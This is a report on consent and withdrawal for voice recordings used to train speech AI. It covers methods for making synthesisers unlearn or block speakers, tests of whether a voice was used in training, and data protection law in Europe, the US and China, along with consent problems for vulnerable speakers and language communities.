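1. The developers make two copies of the trained model. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed, and the other, the student, gets further training.
2. They give the teacher a text without a voice sample. VoiceBox builds speech out of random noise, and when it has no sample to follow, the noise determines the voice. The teacher therefore reads the text in a voice that varies from one attempt to the next.
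3. They give the student the same text with a sample of the withdrawn speaker, and train it to produce the teacher's random-voice speech.
4. They also give the student samples of other speakers and train it to imitate them as before.

Training tries to reduce the student's total error, or loss. VoiceBox gradually turns noise into speech, and the loss is the average squared difference between the direction in which the student changes the sound and the direction that leads to the target. For withdrawn speakers the target is the teacher's speech, and for everyone else it is a real recording. The developers combine the two losses:

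*L* = λ·*L*_remain + (1 − λ)·*L*_forget

Kim and colleagues set λ to 0.2, which gives forgetting 80% of the weight. An error on a withdrawn speaker therefore counts four times as much as an equal error on someone else.

The random voices matter because a fixed disguise would be easy to reverse. If the student always raised the woman's pitch by the same amount, for example, a user could lower it again.

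Kim and colleagues compared their method with several alternatives:

| Version of VoiceBox | Similarity, withdrawn speakers | Similarity, other speakers | Words wrong, withdrawn speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Retrained without the ten speakers | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Pushed away from its original output | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| Sample-guided unlearning | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% |
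| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

A score of 0.169 is about what the researchers found for real recordings of two different people. Similarity alone can be misleading, though, because the model in the third row also scored low, mostly because it had learned to answer the withdrawn speakers' samples with noise. Sample-guided unlearning is a simpler method that uses a real recording of another person as the target. It hid the voices well but made the model noticeably worse at imitating everyone else.

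Teacher-guided unlearning worked in listeners' judgment, lowering their average similarity rating for the withdrawn speakers from 4.44 to 1.28. These ratings are fairly rough, since the listeners rated genuine recordings of the same speakers only 3.89, lower than the original model's imitations.

The method worked about equally well for one, three and ten speakers, but a popular service might receive thousands of requests. It also worked for one person who had never been in the training data, reducing similarity from 0.678 to 0.186. This is encouraging, because many people who want to stop a model from copying their voice never contributed to its training data.

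### Blocking a voice as the model speaks

Lee and colleagues object that teacher-guided unlearning needs more training whenever someone new withdraws. Their alternative, TruS, doesn't change the model's parameters. It stores voice embeddings from people who have opted out and intervenes when a user supplies a sample of one of those people's voices.

As a synthesiser generates speech, each of its layers produces lists of numbers. Lee and colleagues averaged these lists over 30 other speakers. Subtracting the average from the blocked speaker's list shows how she differs from them. TruS scales this difference to a length of 1, which gives a direction *S*, and then reduces the part of her list *X* that points in that direction:

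*X*′ = *X* − α(*X·S*)*S*

Setting α to 1 would remove that part exactly. Lee and colleagues set it to 1.2, which leaves a component one-fifth as large in the opposite direction. To protect the words and the emotion, TruS skips layers and steps where the speaker is already close to the average.

The method only partly hid voices. Similarity fell from 0.657 to 0.477 for people in the training data. For people outside it, similarity fell from 0.668 to 0.488, and the share of wrong words rose from 2.0% to 3.3%. In a separate test on acted speech, the emotion was almost unchanged.

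Those similarity scores look much worse than the 0.169 for teacher-guided unlearning, but the two methods were tested on different synthesisers. Lee and colleagues also tried teacher-guided unlearning on F5-TTS. It took 430 hours on two graphics processors and reduced similarity only to 0.510, while the score for other speakers dropped from 0.678 to 0.549. They used the original team's code but, having invented a rival method, may not have tuned it as well as that team would have. Still, the result suggests that a method can work well on one synthesiser and poorly on another.

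Lee and colleagues also say that the earlier methods can't handle people outside the training data. Kim and colleagues' test suggests they can, but it involved only one such person and still required further training.

A bigger weakness of the TruS results is that they leave out mistakes in recognising who has opted out. Lee and colleagues assumed that the system would never intervene for anyone else, so they gave other speakers the same scores as in the unaltered model. A real service would have to compare each sample with every blocked voice. If 10,000 voices were blocked, an ordinary user would wrongly match one of them about 0.4% of the time, based on the false match rate of about four in 10 million in the celebrity tests described earlier. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches but miss more of the people who had opted out.

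These errors would mainly affect people who sound like someone who has withdrawn. Someone losing her speech to illness, for example, might be unable to make a synthetic copy of her own voice. Kim and colleagues raise the same concern about their method and don't claim to have solved it.

The effectiveness of both methods also depends on which copy of the model people use. A company can enforce TruS on its own servers, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can turn it off. Teacher-guided unlearning is harder to remove because it changes the model itself, but people who already downloaded the original model can keep using it.

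### Keeping a voice in order to block it

A company that blocks a voice has to keep some data that identifies it. TruS needs the speaker's embedding for as long as the block lasts. Teacher-guided unlearning needs her recordings during the extra training, and again each time the developer builds a new model from scratch. If the company deletes all of her voice data at her request, it can no longer stop its next model from imitating her.

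A withdrawal form should therefore ask the speaker whether she wants the company to delete everything or to keep an embedding of her voice solely for blocking. A thief could use the embedding to identify her elsewhere, and she may not trust a company she has just left. But someone who has already found a clone of her voice might accept that risk.

Neither method is known to remove the influence of the woman's recordings on the model. Teacher-guided unlearning changes how the model responds to her voice, but whatever it learned from her about pronunciation or rhythm may remain. Kim and colleagues measured the voices and words the model produced, which can't show whether that learning is gone. TruS removes nothing the model learned. Retraining without her recordings does remove their influence, but the model can still imitate her.

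A company that says it has "unlearned" a speaker should explain which of these things it has done. Most people who withdraw would probably care more about whether the model can imitate their voice. But a promise not to copy a speaker's voice doesn't help someone who objects to the product itself, perhaps because the police use it.

### Can a speaker check whether a model used her voice?

Speakers who don't want to rely on the company's word could use a membership inference test, which looks for signs that particular data helped train a model. Cai and colleagues designed one for speech synthesisers that a developer has fine-tuned on a private set of voices. The tester needs a few recordings of the speaker and access to the finished model, but not to its settings or training data.

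The tester gives the model one of the speaker's recordings as a sample and has it generate the same words. Software then compares the generated voice with the real one. Any good synthesiser will produce a similar voice, but a model trained on the speaker's recordings should come closer, because it has learned details of her voice that the sample doesn't convey.

Cai and colleagues tried this on three synthesisers, each fine-tuned on two collections of British and other English accents. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen speaker from the training data gets a higher score than a randomly chosen speaker who wasn't in it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.841 to close to 1. Accuracy improved with more recordings of the speaker and levelled off at seven to nine, which many people could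 easily supply.

A related test for whether the model was trained on one particular recording reached AUCs between 0.80 and 0.90. This could help someone who suspects that a company used a leaked voice message, but the test requires the exact recording, and the tester would have to train a comparison model.

Even a strong test can produce many false positives when few of the people who use it were in the training data. In one setting, the speaker test identified 85% of the people in the data and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. If 1,000 people tried it and only ten had been in the data, it would correctly flag eight or nine of those ten and wrongly flag about ten others. A positive result would be a good reason to ask the company questions, but by itself it would be weak proof that the person's recordings were used.

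The test also covers only fine-tuning, on a few thousand clips from a small group of speakers. A single clip among the millions used to train a general model should leave a much fainter trace. To run the test, the speaker also has to upload her voice to the service she suspects of misusing it.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, show how tests for whether a recording was used in training can go wrong. They studied two models that take in sound and answer in text, and whose developers had documented the training data. On LibriSpeech, the test seemed to work very well for one model, with an AUC of 0.938. But the training and test recordings differed so much that simple classifiers could tell them apart without using the model. One reached 0.998 from the sound of the recordings, and another scored 1.00 from details such as length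 and file size.

The AUCs for the two models were 0.52 and 0.51 on SPGISpeech, where the simple classifiers did no better than chance. Dong and colleagues conclude that earlier success on common datasets often reflected properties of the datasets rather than what the models had memorized.

Cai and colleagues divided speakers from the same collection at random, so their main results are less open to this objection. However, an individual speaker could easily bring the problem back by comparing her studio recordings with a friend's phone messages, because a difference in scores might come from the microphones. She would need comparison speakers who had recorded in similar conditions and definitely weren't in the training data.

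Voice blocking would probably defeat the speaker test as well. The test checks for unusually close imitation, but after teacher-guided unlearning, the model responds to a sample of the speaker's voice by speaking in a random one. Her score would be low even if the company had trained on hours of her speech, so a low score after unlearning can't show that her data is gone.

Developers can also reduce a model's memory of individual clips from the start, which would leave less to undo if a speaker later withdrew. Differentially private training limits how much each example can change the model and adds random noise to the changes. When Cai and colleagues used it on one of the synthesisers, scores on both tests fell to between 0.52 and 0.54, but they warn that the method usually reduces speech quality.

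### Records that make withdrawal possible

Since outside tests are so uncertain, withdrawal depends mainly on the collector's own records. The collector needs a secure list linking each contributor to all of her clips, including those in old releases, and to the embeddings, cleaned audio and synthetic speech made from them. The collector should also give contributors a withdrawal code when they record, so that it can find their clips even if they have closed their accounts or never gave a name.

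The collector should record who received each version and how to contact them. Its terms should require recipients to delete withdrawn clips by a set date and confirm the deletion. It should publish a list of withdrawn clip numbers with each new version, so that people who maintain other datasets don't have to compare files to find the changes. The list should contain only the numbers, because a list of withdrawn voices would expose the people who asked to leave.

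Developers need a record of which clips, synthetic recordings and older models they used to build each model. Without this record, a company can't tell a speaker which products it built using her voice, let alone estimate the cost of retraining them. Developers should also keep the ID numbers of withdrawn clips, or they could restore the clips from an old backup and use them in the next training run.

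With these records, a collector could offer grades of withdrawal like those in biobanks, such as ending new uses but allowing existing ones to continue. What it can truthfully promise depends on how far the recording has travelled:

| When the speaker withdraws | What the form can promise | What it should warn her about |
|---|---|---|
| Before release or training | The collector will delete her recordings and everything made from them | It may keep a record that she took part |
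| After controlled release | It will also tell every approved user to delete their copies | It can't be certain that all of them will |
| After open release | It will leave her out of new versions and notify the downloaders it knows about | Other copies may circulate permanently |
| After training | It will not use her recordings to train any new model | Existing models may stay in use, and deleting her data won't stop them from imitating her |

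A developer could promise more in the last case, such as retraining within a year or blocking the speaker's voice, but only if it has budgeted for the work and tested the method on its own model. Unless the law requires more, "You can withdraw at any time" should come with an explanation of what withdrawal will do at each stage. The form should also give the planned dates of release and first training, and the collector should send a reminder a few weeks before each, while it can still delete everything.

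## What does the law require of consent to voice collection?

European law requires a legal basis for every use of a recording that could identify someone, and consent is only one option. American law depends more on who is collecting, how old the speaker is, which state she lives in and what the software does with her voice. In much of the United States, a company can train on adults' speech without asking, but in Illinois it may owe a speaker at least $1,000 for measuring her voice without a signed release.

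### What European consent has to include

The EU's main data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. The collector must be able to prove that the speaker agreed, and must keep the request for consent distinct from other matters in the same document. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. An Alexa skill that takes consent by voice but has a different procedure for withdrawing it would probably not meet that standard.

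A speaker should also be able to accept one purpose and refuse another. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, applied this to voice assistants in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021). The guidelines distinguish four purposes: carrying out a user's request, improving the speech model, identifying the user by voice, and profiling her for advertising. Under a separate EU privacy directive, the provider can access data on her device without consent to carry out her request, but needs consent to access it for any other purpose, including training.

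Payment can undermine consent. The EDPB released its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* for public comment in April 2026. In the draft, the board accepts payments that cover lost earnings but is more doubtful about payments that make up a significant part of someone's regular income. A European project that recruited mostly students and unemployed people, as *AfriVoices-KE* did in Kenya, would have to consider whether they needed the money too much to refuse.

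Signing an ethics form does not necessarily count as consent under the GDPR. A university may need a speaker's consent to take part in a study but rely on a law about public-interest research, rather than her consent, to use her data. The European Data Protection Board allows one form to ask for both consent to take part and consent to data use if the two requests are clearly distinct.

### Broad consent, but only for research

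Recital 33, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the GDPR, allows people to consent to certain areas of scientific research when the exact purposes aren't yet known. Under the EDPB guidelines, "scientific research" is too vague by itself, but cancer research would be specific enough, as would genetic research to find better treatments. By analogy, "research on recognising disordered speech" would probably be specific enough, while "AI research" probably wouldn't.

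The collector also has to make up for the missing detail. The guidelines recommend a webpage describing each project and a way to get updates, and suggest other safeguards such as an independent oversight body or a time limit on the consent. In one example, a network of hospitals collects new data for five years after a patient agrees, then asks for her consent again. This partly solves the expiry problem that Ploug and Holm describe.

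The EDPB says the collector should ask participants about a new project if it falls outside the agreed area or what they would reasonably expect. It calls this dynamic consent, which is closer to Bruns and Winkler's definition than to the platform with adjustable settings that CHRIS uses. Collectors can combine broad and dynamic consent.

Companies can do scientific research too. The guidelines list six signs of it: a systematic method, ethical standards, results that others can check, independent and qualified researchers, the aim of adding to society's knowledge or wellbeing, and the potential to contribute something new. One example that qualifies is a start-up that studies bias in AI with a university and publishes the results. A company that trains a secret model for its next product would have difficulty showing several of these signs, so it might not be able to rely on Recital 33.

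### When a voice counts as biometric data

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of especially sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Sensitive data includes health data and biometric data used to identify a person uniquely.

The GDPR defines biometric data as the product of "specific technical processing" that allows or confirms the unique identification of a person, so a voice recording isn't automatically biometric. When a draft of the voice assistant guidelines called voice data "inherently biometric", the European Banking Federation (EBF, 2021) objected that this ignored the identification requirement. Banks had an interest in a narrow definition, but the EBF was right about the wording of the law.

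A speaker embedding that a bank uses to check a caller's identity clearly meets the test. According to Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board Issues Draft Guidance on Virtual Voice Assistants*, consent is free under the draft only if users have an equivalent option that doesn't use a voiceprint.

Embeddings that set a synthesiser's voice are harder to classify. They can identify the speaker, but the developer isn't using them for that, so it could argue that Article 9 doesn't apply. I would not advise a collector to rely on that argument when it can ask for explicit consent instead.

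Health data is a bigger problem for speech corpora. The EDPB treats data as sensitive if someone could deduce sensitive information from it, so recordings of people with dysarthria probably qualify even without a diagnosis attached. Scraped speech can contain sensitive statements too. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) quotes an EU court ruling that when data is collected in bulk and the collector can't separate the sensitive items at the time of collection, a single one brings the whole set under the ban on processing sensitive data.

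An exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. A podcaster who talks about her own depression on air has probably done so, but the exception doesn't cover what she says about her brother's depression, because he didn't make it public himself.

### Are unnamed recordings and trained models personal data?

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. Data counts as anonymous only if no one could identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used", taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology. Removing the speaker's name is therefore not enough if speaker recognition software could match the voice to a video online.

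Whether a recording is personal data can depend on who holds it. It is personal data for a collector that keeps a list of the speakers' names, but may not be for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. However, recipients of a speech corpus can usually try the voice matching described earlier, so most collectors should assume that the recordings they share are personal data for the recipients too.

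The EDPB guidelines also warn against implying to people that their data will be anonymous when the collector has only replaced their names with codes. The sample promise in NACC's template that "you will not be identified" would therefore be risky in Europe.

Trained models can be personal data as well. The EDPB opinion includes an example of a model that can't be anonymous: one fine-tuned on someone's recordings to mimic her voice. Under the opinion, other models are anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, and so is the chance of obtaining such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators are to judge this case by case.

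A speech recogniser that only outputs text has a good chance of passing. It is less clear whether a zero-shot synthesiser would pass. Kim and colleagues' retraining experiment suggests that its imitations depend mostly on the clip supplied, not on the training data. But the opinion lists membership inference among the attacks developers should test against, and Cai and colleagues' test might count against some fine-tuned synthesisers.

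### Training without asking

A European collector can gather voice recordings without consent if it has a legitimate interest that passes the three-step test described in the EDPB opinion. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The collector must need the data to pursue that interest and have no less intrusive way to do so. Finally, its interest must outweigh the speaker's interests and rights.

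Much depends on what speakers could reasonably expect. Regulators may consider whether the recording was public, where it came from, whether the speaker had any relationship with the collector, and whether she knew it was online. A line in a privacy policy is not enough to establish that speakers could expect the collection. Developers can improve their legal position by waiting between collection and training to give people time to object, offering an unconditional opt-out, and skipping websites that prohibit scraping.

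Legitimate interest doesn't lift the ban in Article 9, so a developer that scrapes interviews with patients would also need an exception to it.

The EU may soon make it easier to rely on legitimate interest. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Council's version would add an article to the GDPR confirming that organisations can develop and run AI on this basis. Many companies already train AI on this basis, but the legality of doing so has been disputed.

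White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council also rejected the Commission's proposal to change the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the Council's position, speech corpora would remain personal data by much the same test as today.

None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart in early October. In *AI* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb calls the Council's plan "digital expropriation". That is a strong phrase for a rule that would keep the balancing test, but noyb has a point about voices, because an opt-out does little for someone who doesn't know that a company has her recording.

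### Erasure in Europe

When a speaker withdraws her consent, the collector must erase her recordings if she asks, unless it has another legal basis for keeping them. Training done before she withdrew remains lawful. But if a company fine-tuned a model on her voice with her consent, the model contains her data, so the company would need a new legal basis to keep using it.

Researchers can refuse to erase data if doing so would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB expects this to be rare in large datasets, where one person's data seldom matters much. Common Voice, which has many thousands of volunteers, would therefore find it hard to refuse a request from one of them. Saar-Voice, which has nine speakers, would have a stronger case for refusing, even though it promised them that they could withdraw at any time.

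Under the EDPB opinion, regulators who find that training was unlawful may fine the developer, order it to erase part or all of the dataset or, if proportionate, order it to erase the model. They may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. Companies that use someone else's model should also check how the developer got its data. However, if the finished model is anonymous, the EDPB thinks that unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use. In that case, a developer that scraped voices illegally could be fined but keep its speech recogniser.

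### American research rules

The Common Rule regulates human-participant research that US federal agencies conduct or fund. It covers Bridge2AI-Voice, for example, but generally not a company using its own money to train a product.

A 2018 revision added an official form of broad consent, which lets researchers store identifiable information collected for another purpose and use it in later studies. When asking for this consent, researchers must describe the types of research, the information involved, the kinds of institution that might receive it and how long they may keep it. If researchers don't plan to tell people about individual studies, they must say so.

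This broad consent is optional. Researchers can instead ask for consent to a single study, ask an ethics board to waive consent when the risk is minimal and the study couldn't practicably go ahead otherwise, or use recordings whose speakers they can't readily identify. The Common Rule protects only private information, so a team that downloads public podcasts and never contacts the speakers usually isn't doing human-subjects research under the rule.

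If someone refuses broad consent, an ethics board can't later waive consent for the same kind of use of their identifiable data. This rule protects people who refuse, but it also discourages institutions from asking, because an institution that offers broad consent has to keep track of every refusal.

"Identifiable" has a narrower meaning here than in Europe. It applies only if the investigator can readily ascertain who the person is, even if someone else could do so. Federal agencies are supposed to re-examine the definition at least every four years, and speaker recognition would be a good reason to do so. The medical privacy law HIPAA is stricter for hospitals. It lists voiceprints among 18 kinds of identifier to remove from records, unless an expert finds the risk of identification very small.

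### Voiceprints in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 protects voiceprints, fingerprints and scans of the face, hand and eye. Before a private company collects a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, for what specific purpose and for how long, and the person must sign a release, which can be electronic. The company must destroy the voiceprint once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

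People can sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself, and can claim $1,000 if it was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated collection of the same voiceprint by the same method counts as one violation.

The act doesn't define "voiceprint". In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a case about photographs, a federal judge described a biometric identifier as a set of measurements used to identify a person, rather than the photograph or recording they came from. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), an appeals court added that the data must be able to identify someone. On this reading, the act doesn't cover storing and transcribing a clip, but it may cover computing a speaker embedding from it.

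Many voice cases are therefore disputes about what the software does. A customer sued McDonald's over an automated drive-through, and in 2022 a federal judge let the main claim proceed because the software had allegedly measured features of the customer's voice, such as pitch, in addition to recognizing the words. In December 2025, an Illinois resident sued Fireflies.AI, whose software takes notes in online meetings. She says it made a voiceprint of her although she had never opened an account. The pending cases brought by journalists and narrators raise the bigger question of whether training a speech model involves collecting voiceprints at all.

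The act forbids companies to sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from voiceprints, even if the speaker has signed a release. It exempts government bodies, many financial institutions and information captured from patients in a health care setting.

### Children's recordings and orders to delete models

American companies have much less freedom with children under 13. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a parent's verified consent before an online service aimed at children collects their personal information, including recordings of their voices. A narrow exception covers services that use a recording only to answer the child's request and then delete it immediately.

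The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, amended its rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply. The rule now lists voiceprints as personal information and bans keeping children's data indefinitely. Parents must be able to agree to collection without agreeing to disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC said that disclosure to train AI is not integral. A company that makes a talking toy would need a parent's separate consent before giving recordings to an AI developer for training. The rule therefore requires tiered consent, though it does not cover most non-profits.

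In the best-known voice case, the US government accused Amazon in 2023 of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failing to fully honour parents' deletion requests. The government said the recordings were valuable for training because children speak differently from adults. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, delete the data of inactive child accounts and stop creating or improving its models with recordings that people had asked it to delete.

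The FTC has gone further in other cases by ordering companies to delete the models themselves. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo app that had misled users about its facial recognition feature, to delete the facial recognition models it had built with their photos. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to delete algorithms built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without parental consent. Both companies were small players in AI, and nobody knows whether the FTC would order a company to delete a speech model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

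### Texas and China

Texas also requires consent before a company captures a voiceprint for a commercial purpose, but only the state's attorney general can sue. Since January 2026, the law has exempted biometric data used to develop AI, unless someone uses the system to identify particular people. A company may therefore be able to build a speech synthesiser in Texas that would put it at legal risk in Illinois.

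China's Personal Information Protection Law has no general legitimate-interest basis, so consent matters more than it does under European law. A collector that relies on consent needs separate consent to use biometric data, to give personal data to another organisation, to publish it or to send it abroad. As written, these requirements are closer to a tiered consent form for voice recordings than European law is. Collectors can make reasonable use of information that is already public unless the person refuses.

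### Reusing recognition recordings for a synthesiser

Suppose a company has recordings from volunteers in Germany and Illinois who all ticked a box agreeing to help "improve speech recognition". The company now wants to use those recordings to train a commercial speech synthesiser.

In Germany, the volunteers' consent to the use of their recordings for speech recognition doesn't cover training a speech synthesiser. The company can't rely on broad consent either, because the volunteers agreed to one purpose and it is building a product. It could try to rely on legitimate interest, but it would have to show that the new use was compatible with the old one and that volunteers could have expected it. The original consent form is good evidence that they couldn't. The company also has their email addresses, which makes it hard to justify not asking them. Its case would be weaker still if it wanted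 to fine-tune the synthesiser on one volunteer's voice.

The safest course is to write to the volunteers, explain the synthesiser, ask separately for consent to imitate their own voices, and leave out anyone who doesn't reply. If the company goes ahead without asking, a regulator could order it to delete the recordings or the model.

In Illinois, the first thing to check is what the training software computes from the recordings. If it uses only audio and transcripts, the company can argue that it never collects a voiceprint and so needs no release. If it computes speaker embeddings, perhaps only to group the clips by speaker, the old tick-box is almost certainly inadequate because it doesn't mention voiceprints or how long the company will keep them. With 10,000 Illinois volunteers, the company could face claims of $10 million for negligence or $50 million for recklessness. The company could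 remove most of that risk by grouping the clips another way, but the volunteers would have no more say than before.

### Which consent models the law allows

| Law | Broad consent | Tiered consent | Dynamic consent | Consent may be unnecessary for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Allowed for a defined area of research, with safeguards; risky for products | Expected when consent covers several purposes | Allowed; needed for research outside an earlier broad consent, unless another basis applies | Public-interest research and some training under legitimate interest |
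| US Common Rule | Allowed for storage and later research | Allowed | Allowed | Public speech, unidentifiable recordings and studies with a waiver |
| Illinois | Risky, because the release must state a specific purpose and period | Allowed | Useful when the purpose changes | Recordings that nobody turns into voiceprints |
| COPPA | Risky | Required for non-essential sharing, including for AI training | Useful when the purpose changes | Answering a child's request and deleting the audio at once |
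| China | Risky | Required for biometric data, sharing, publication and export | Useful when the purpose changes | Reasonable use of public information |

A collector that asks for consent when it doesn't have to should still respect the answer. The EDPB says researchers who offer consent as an extra safeguard must honor it, even if they rely on another legal basis. In the United States, the FTC can treat a broken promise about data as deception. The company with the German and Illinois volunteers could have trained on strangers' public recordings with less legal trouble than on recordings of people it had asked for consent.

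## When is one person's consent not enough?

Broad, tiered and dynamic consent all rely on the assumption that the person signing the form is an adult who understands the terms, is free to refuse and is deciding only about her own voice. This assumption fails for a visitor whose voice ends up in someone else's recording, for many people with dementia, for an employee whose employer wants the recording, and for speakers of a small language, whose recordings can help or expose everyone else who speaks it.

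### Visitors, carers and passers-by

Some researchers want to follow a disease by recording patients' speech continuously instead of only at appointments. The microphone then also picks up people talking to the patient or walking past, who may not know it is there. Malo and colleagues describe getting consent from all of them as "highly unfeasible". It would take too much work, and a patient who has to explain the microphone to a visitor may reveal an illness she would rather keep private.

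Even the patient can't fully consent to continuous recording, because she doesn't know what will happen that day. The recording might include someone in the bathroom, or a threat that researchers are legally obliged to report. Carers may object to being monitored.

Dynamic consent can't help the visitor, who has no account. Creating one to protect her privacy would require collecting her name and contact details. Software could instead keep only speech that matches the patient's voice, but it would have to measure the visitor's voice to rule out a match. That seems acceptable if the device does the matching itself and immediately discards everything except the patient's speech. The software would still make mistakes, and the patient's half of a conversation can reveal a lot about what the visitor said.

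A simpler solution is to have the patient start each recording herself. Malo and colleagues cite a review of Alzheimer's monitoring which suggests that interacting with a device reminds people that it is recording and makes them feel less watched. The researchers lose the all-day data, but the patient can choose a moment when she is alone. If a study needs continuous recording, an ethics committee should decide whether the risk to bystanders is acceptable, because the patient can't accept it on their behalf.

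### People who can't decide, or soon won't be able to

Children and people with advanced dementia usually need someone else to consent for them, which researchers call proxy consent. Researchers may also ask the participant for assent, a simpler agreement to take part.

*The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups* draws on interviews with representatives of 11 companies in early 2025. One company that recorded people with dementia used verbal assent, proxy consent and written forms handed out by a nurse. Another, whose research includes dementia and children's developmental conditions, used methods ranging from simple assent to a signed form with a plain-language explanation. The researchers contacted 27 companies through a network that probably favoured those already interested in ethics, so practice elsewhere may be worse.

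A Canadian company that analyses the speech of people with Alzheimer's and Huntington's disease leaves consent in clinical trials to the drug company running the trial. Its representative said, "we're not approving their consent language". It makes sense for patients to go through one consent process instead of two, but a drug company's form is mainly about the drug, and the speech company is better placed to explain what a voice recording can reveal. The speech company could supply a paragraph explaining this and refuse recordings from trials that leave the paragraph out.

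Someone in the early stages of dementia may sign a form and later lose the ability to withdraw, even through an online account. The form should ask in advance what she would want, as the CHRIS form does, and let her name a person to decide for her. Researchers should also stop if she becomes distressed, even if her proxy has consented. Malo and colleagues note that some speaking tasks can humiliate and anger people with Alzheimer's.

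Children gain the ability to decide as they grow up, so a collector should ask them again when they become adults. Until then, it should not release their recordings openly, because nobody can reverse an open release. Mozilla Data Collective's *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025) prohibit personal data about under-18s unless the platform approves it in writing.

Leaving all these people out would protect them in one way but also harm them. Researchers often exclude people with aphasia, a language disorder, because including them is difficult, although they could benefit greatly from speech technology. A proxy can reasonably agree to controlled research that might help people with the same condition. A proxy's consent to open release or voice cloning is much harder to justify.

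The organization that collected a recording may also close during the contributor's lifetime. One of the 11 companies had run out of money and stopped operating while it still held psychiatric voice recordings. Its consent forms were based on the assumption that someone would continue to look after the data. None of the representatives described a plan for the recordings if their company closed, and people with limited capacity are especially unlikely to ask what happened to theirs.

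### Employees and people who need the money

Another of the companies screens workers' mental health from their voices as a mandatory part of occupational health checks. Its representative described a one-page consent form and said the company deletes the data of anyone who withdraws. The researchers still recorded its consent format as "None", which seems fair, because workers who have to make the recording aren't free to refuse. The company had not sought approval from an ethics board, known in the United States as an IRB, and its representative asked what an IRB was.

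The company also gives anonymised data to research organisations for free, so a recording that someone made to satisfy an employer can end up in a study. Even if an employer may require the health check, workers should be able to refuse the research without the employer finding out who refused.

Payment puts a different kind of pressure on people. Someone who turns down a paid recording loses the money on offer, but not the job she already has. The companies' payments varied widely:

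| Company's headquarters and focus | What participants received |
|---|---|
| United States, respiratory disease | At least $25 in the US, up to a few hundred dollars for longer studies |
| Canada, dementia and other brain conditions | About $20 an hour |
| Canada, diabetes | A few dollars a day in India; the US rate would be "a lot more" |
| Germany, mental health | Payment for healthy volunteers, mostly nothing for patients |
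| Argentina, Parkinson's and Alzheimer's | Meals and transport |
| Australia, neurological disease | Nothing, apart from "the joy of participating" |

The pressure that payment puts on people who need money is a serious concern if the money buys permission for something with lasting risks, such as public release. It is a weaker objection to paying people for their time, as most jobs do. Paying less doesn't solve the problem, because a person who needs a few dollars is still under pressure, and the company gets her recording more cheaply.

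Lower pay in India may partly reflect lower local wages, but the diabetes company planned to launch its product in Canada first. The respiratory company had recorded about 50,000 people in India and 10,000 in four African countries, but fewer than 1,000 in Europe. Seven of the 11 companies had developed commercial products from their research data, and three more were doing so.

Not paying people can be more unfair than paying them, as the Argentine company shows. It covers only meals and transport for the people it works with, who include Indigenous people in Peru, while it keeps the data proprietary and has 32 clients. Withholding payment may remove one reason for people to agree against their better judgment, but it also leaves all the income with the company. Some companies may believe they aren't allowed to pay. A representative of another company thought ethical codes in India prohibited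 payment, though the diabetes company had paid people there.

People can also be happy to donate their voices. Mozilla Foundation's *Creating Community Driven Datasets* (2023) reports that volunteers on projects for Kinyarwanda, Kiswahili and Luganda enjoyed learning, meeting others and working towards a shared goal, and that payment was not central to what they valued. But they were building something for their own languages. Maseno University, in Kenya, points out that communities with a history of exploitation may see little appeal in giving data to foreign technology companies for nothing.

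A company that will own the result should therefore pay for people's time and let them keep the money if they later withdraw.

### Guardianship of a language

A speech recogniser trained on recordings of a few dozen volunteers could bring voice tools to millions of others who speak the same language, but it could also help a government monitor their calls. The volunteers can't consent to that for everyone else, and one volunteer has little power to demand anything in return for their recordings.

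Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster and technology organisation in New Zealand, deals with this by acting as a guardian. It belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes, in the far north, according to the national public broadcaster RNZ (2024). Its *Kaitiakitanga License* is named after the Māori word for guardianship. According to the licence, simply opening access to Māori tools and data would allow Māori to be "colonised digitally".

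Te Hiku Media's terms vary by product. People who use Rongo, a pronunciation app, make Te Hiku Media the guardian of the data they share. It may use the data to improve its pronunciation and speech recognition models, but only for purposes that fit Māori values and customs and support the language. People who upload recordings to Kaituhi, a transcription tool, remain the guardians of those recordings, and Te Hiku Media forbids using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Both products rely on Papa Reo, which lets other software use its speech technology. Kukutai (2024) reports that Papa Reo's licence also bans surveillance and tracking.

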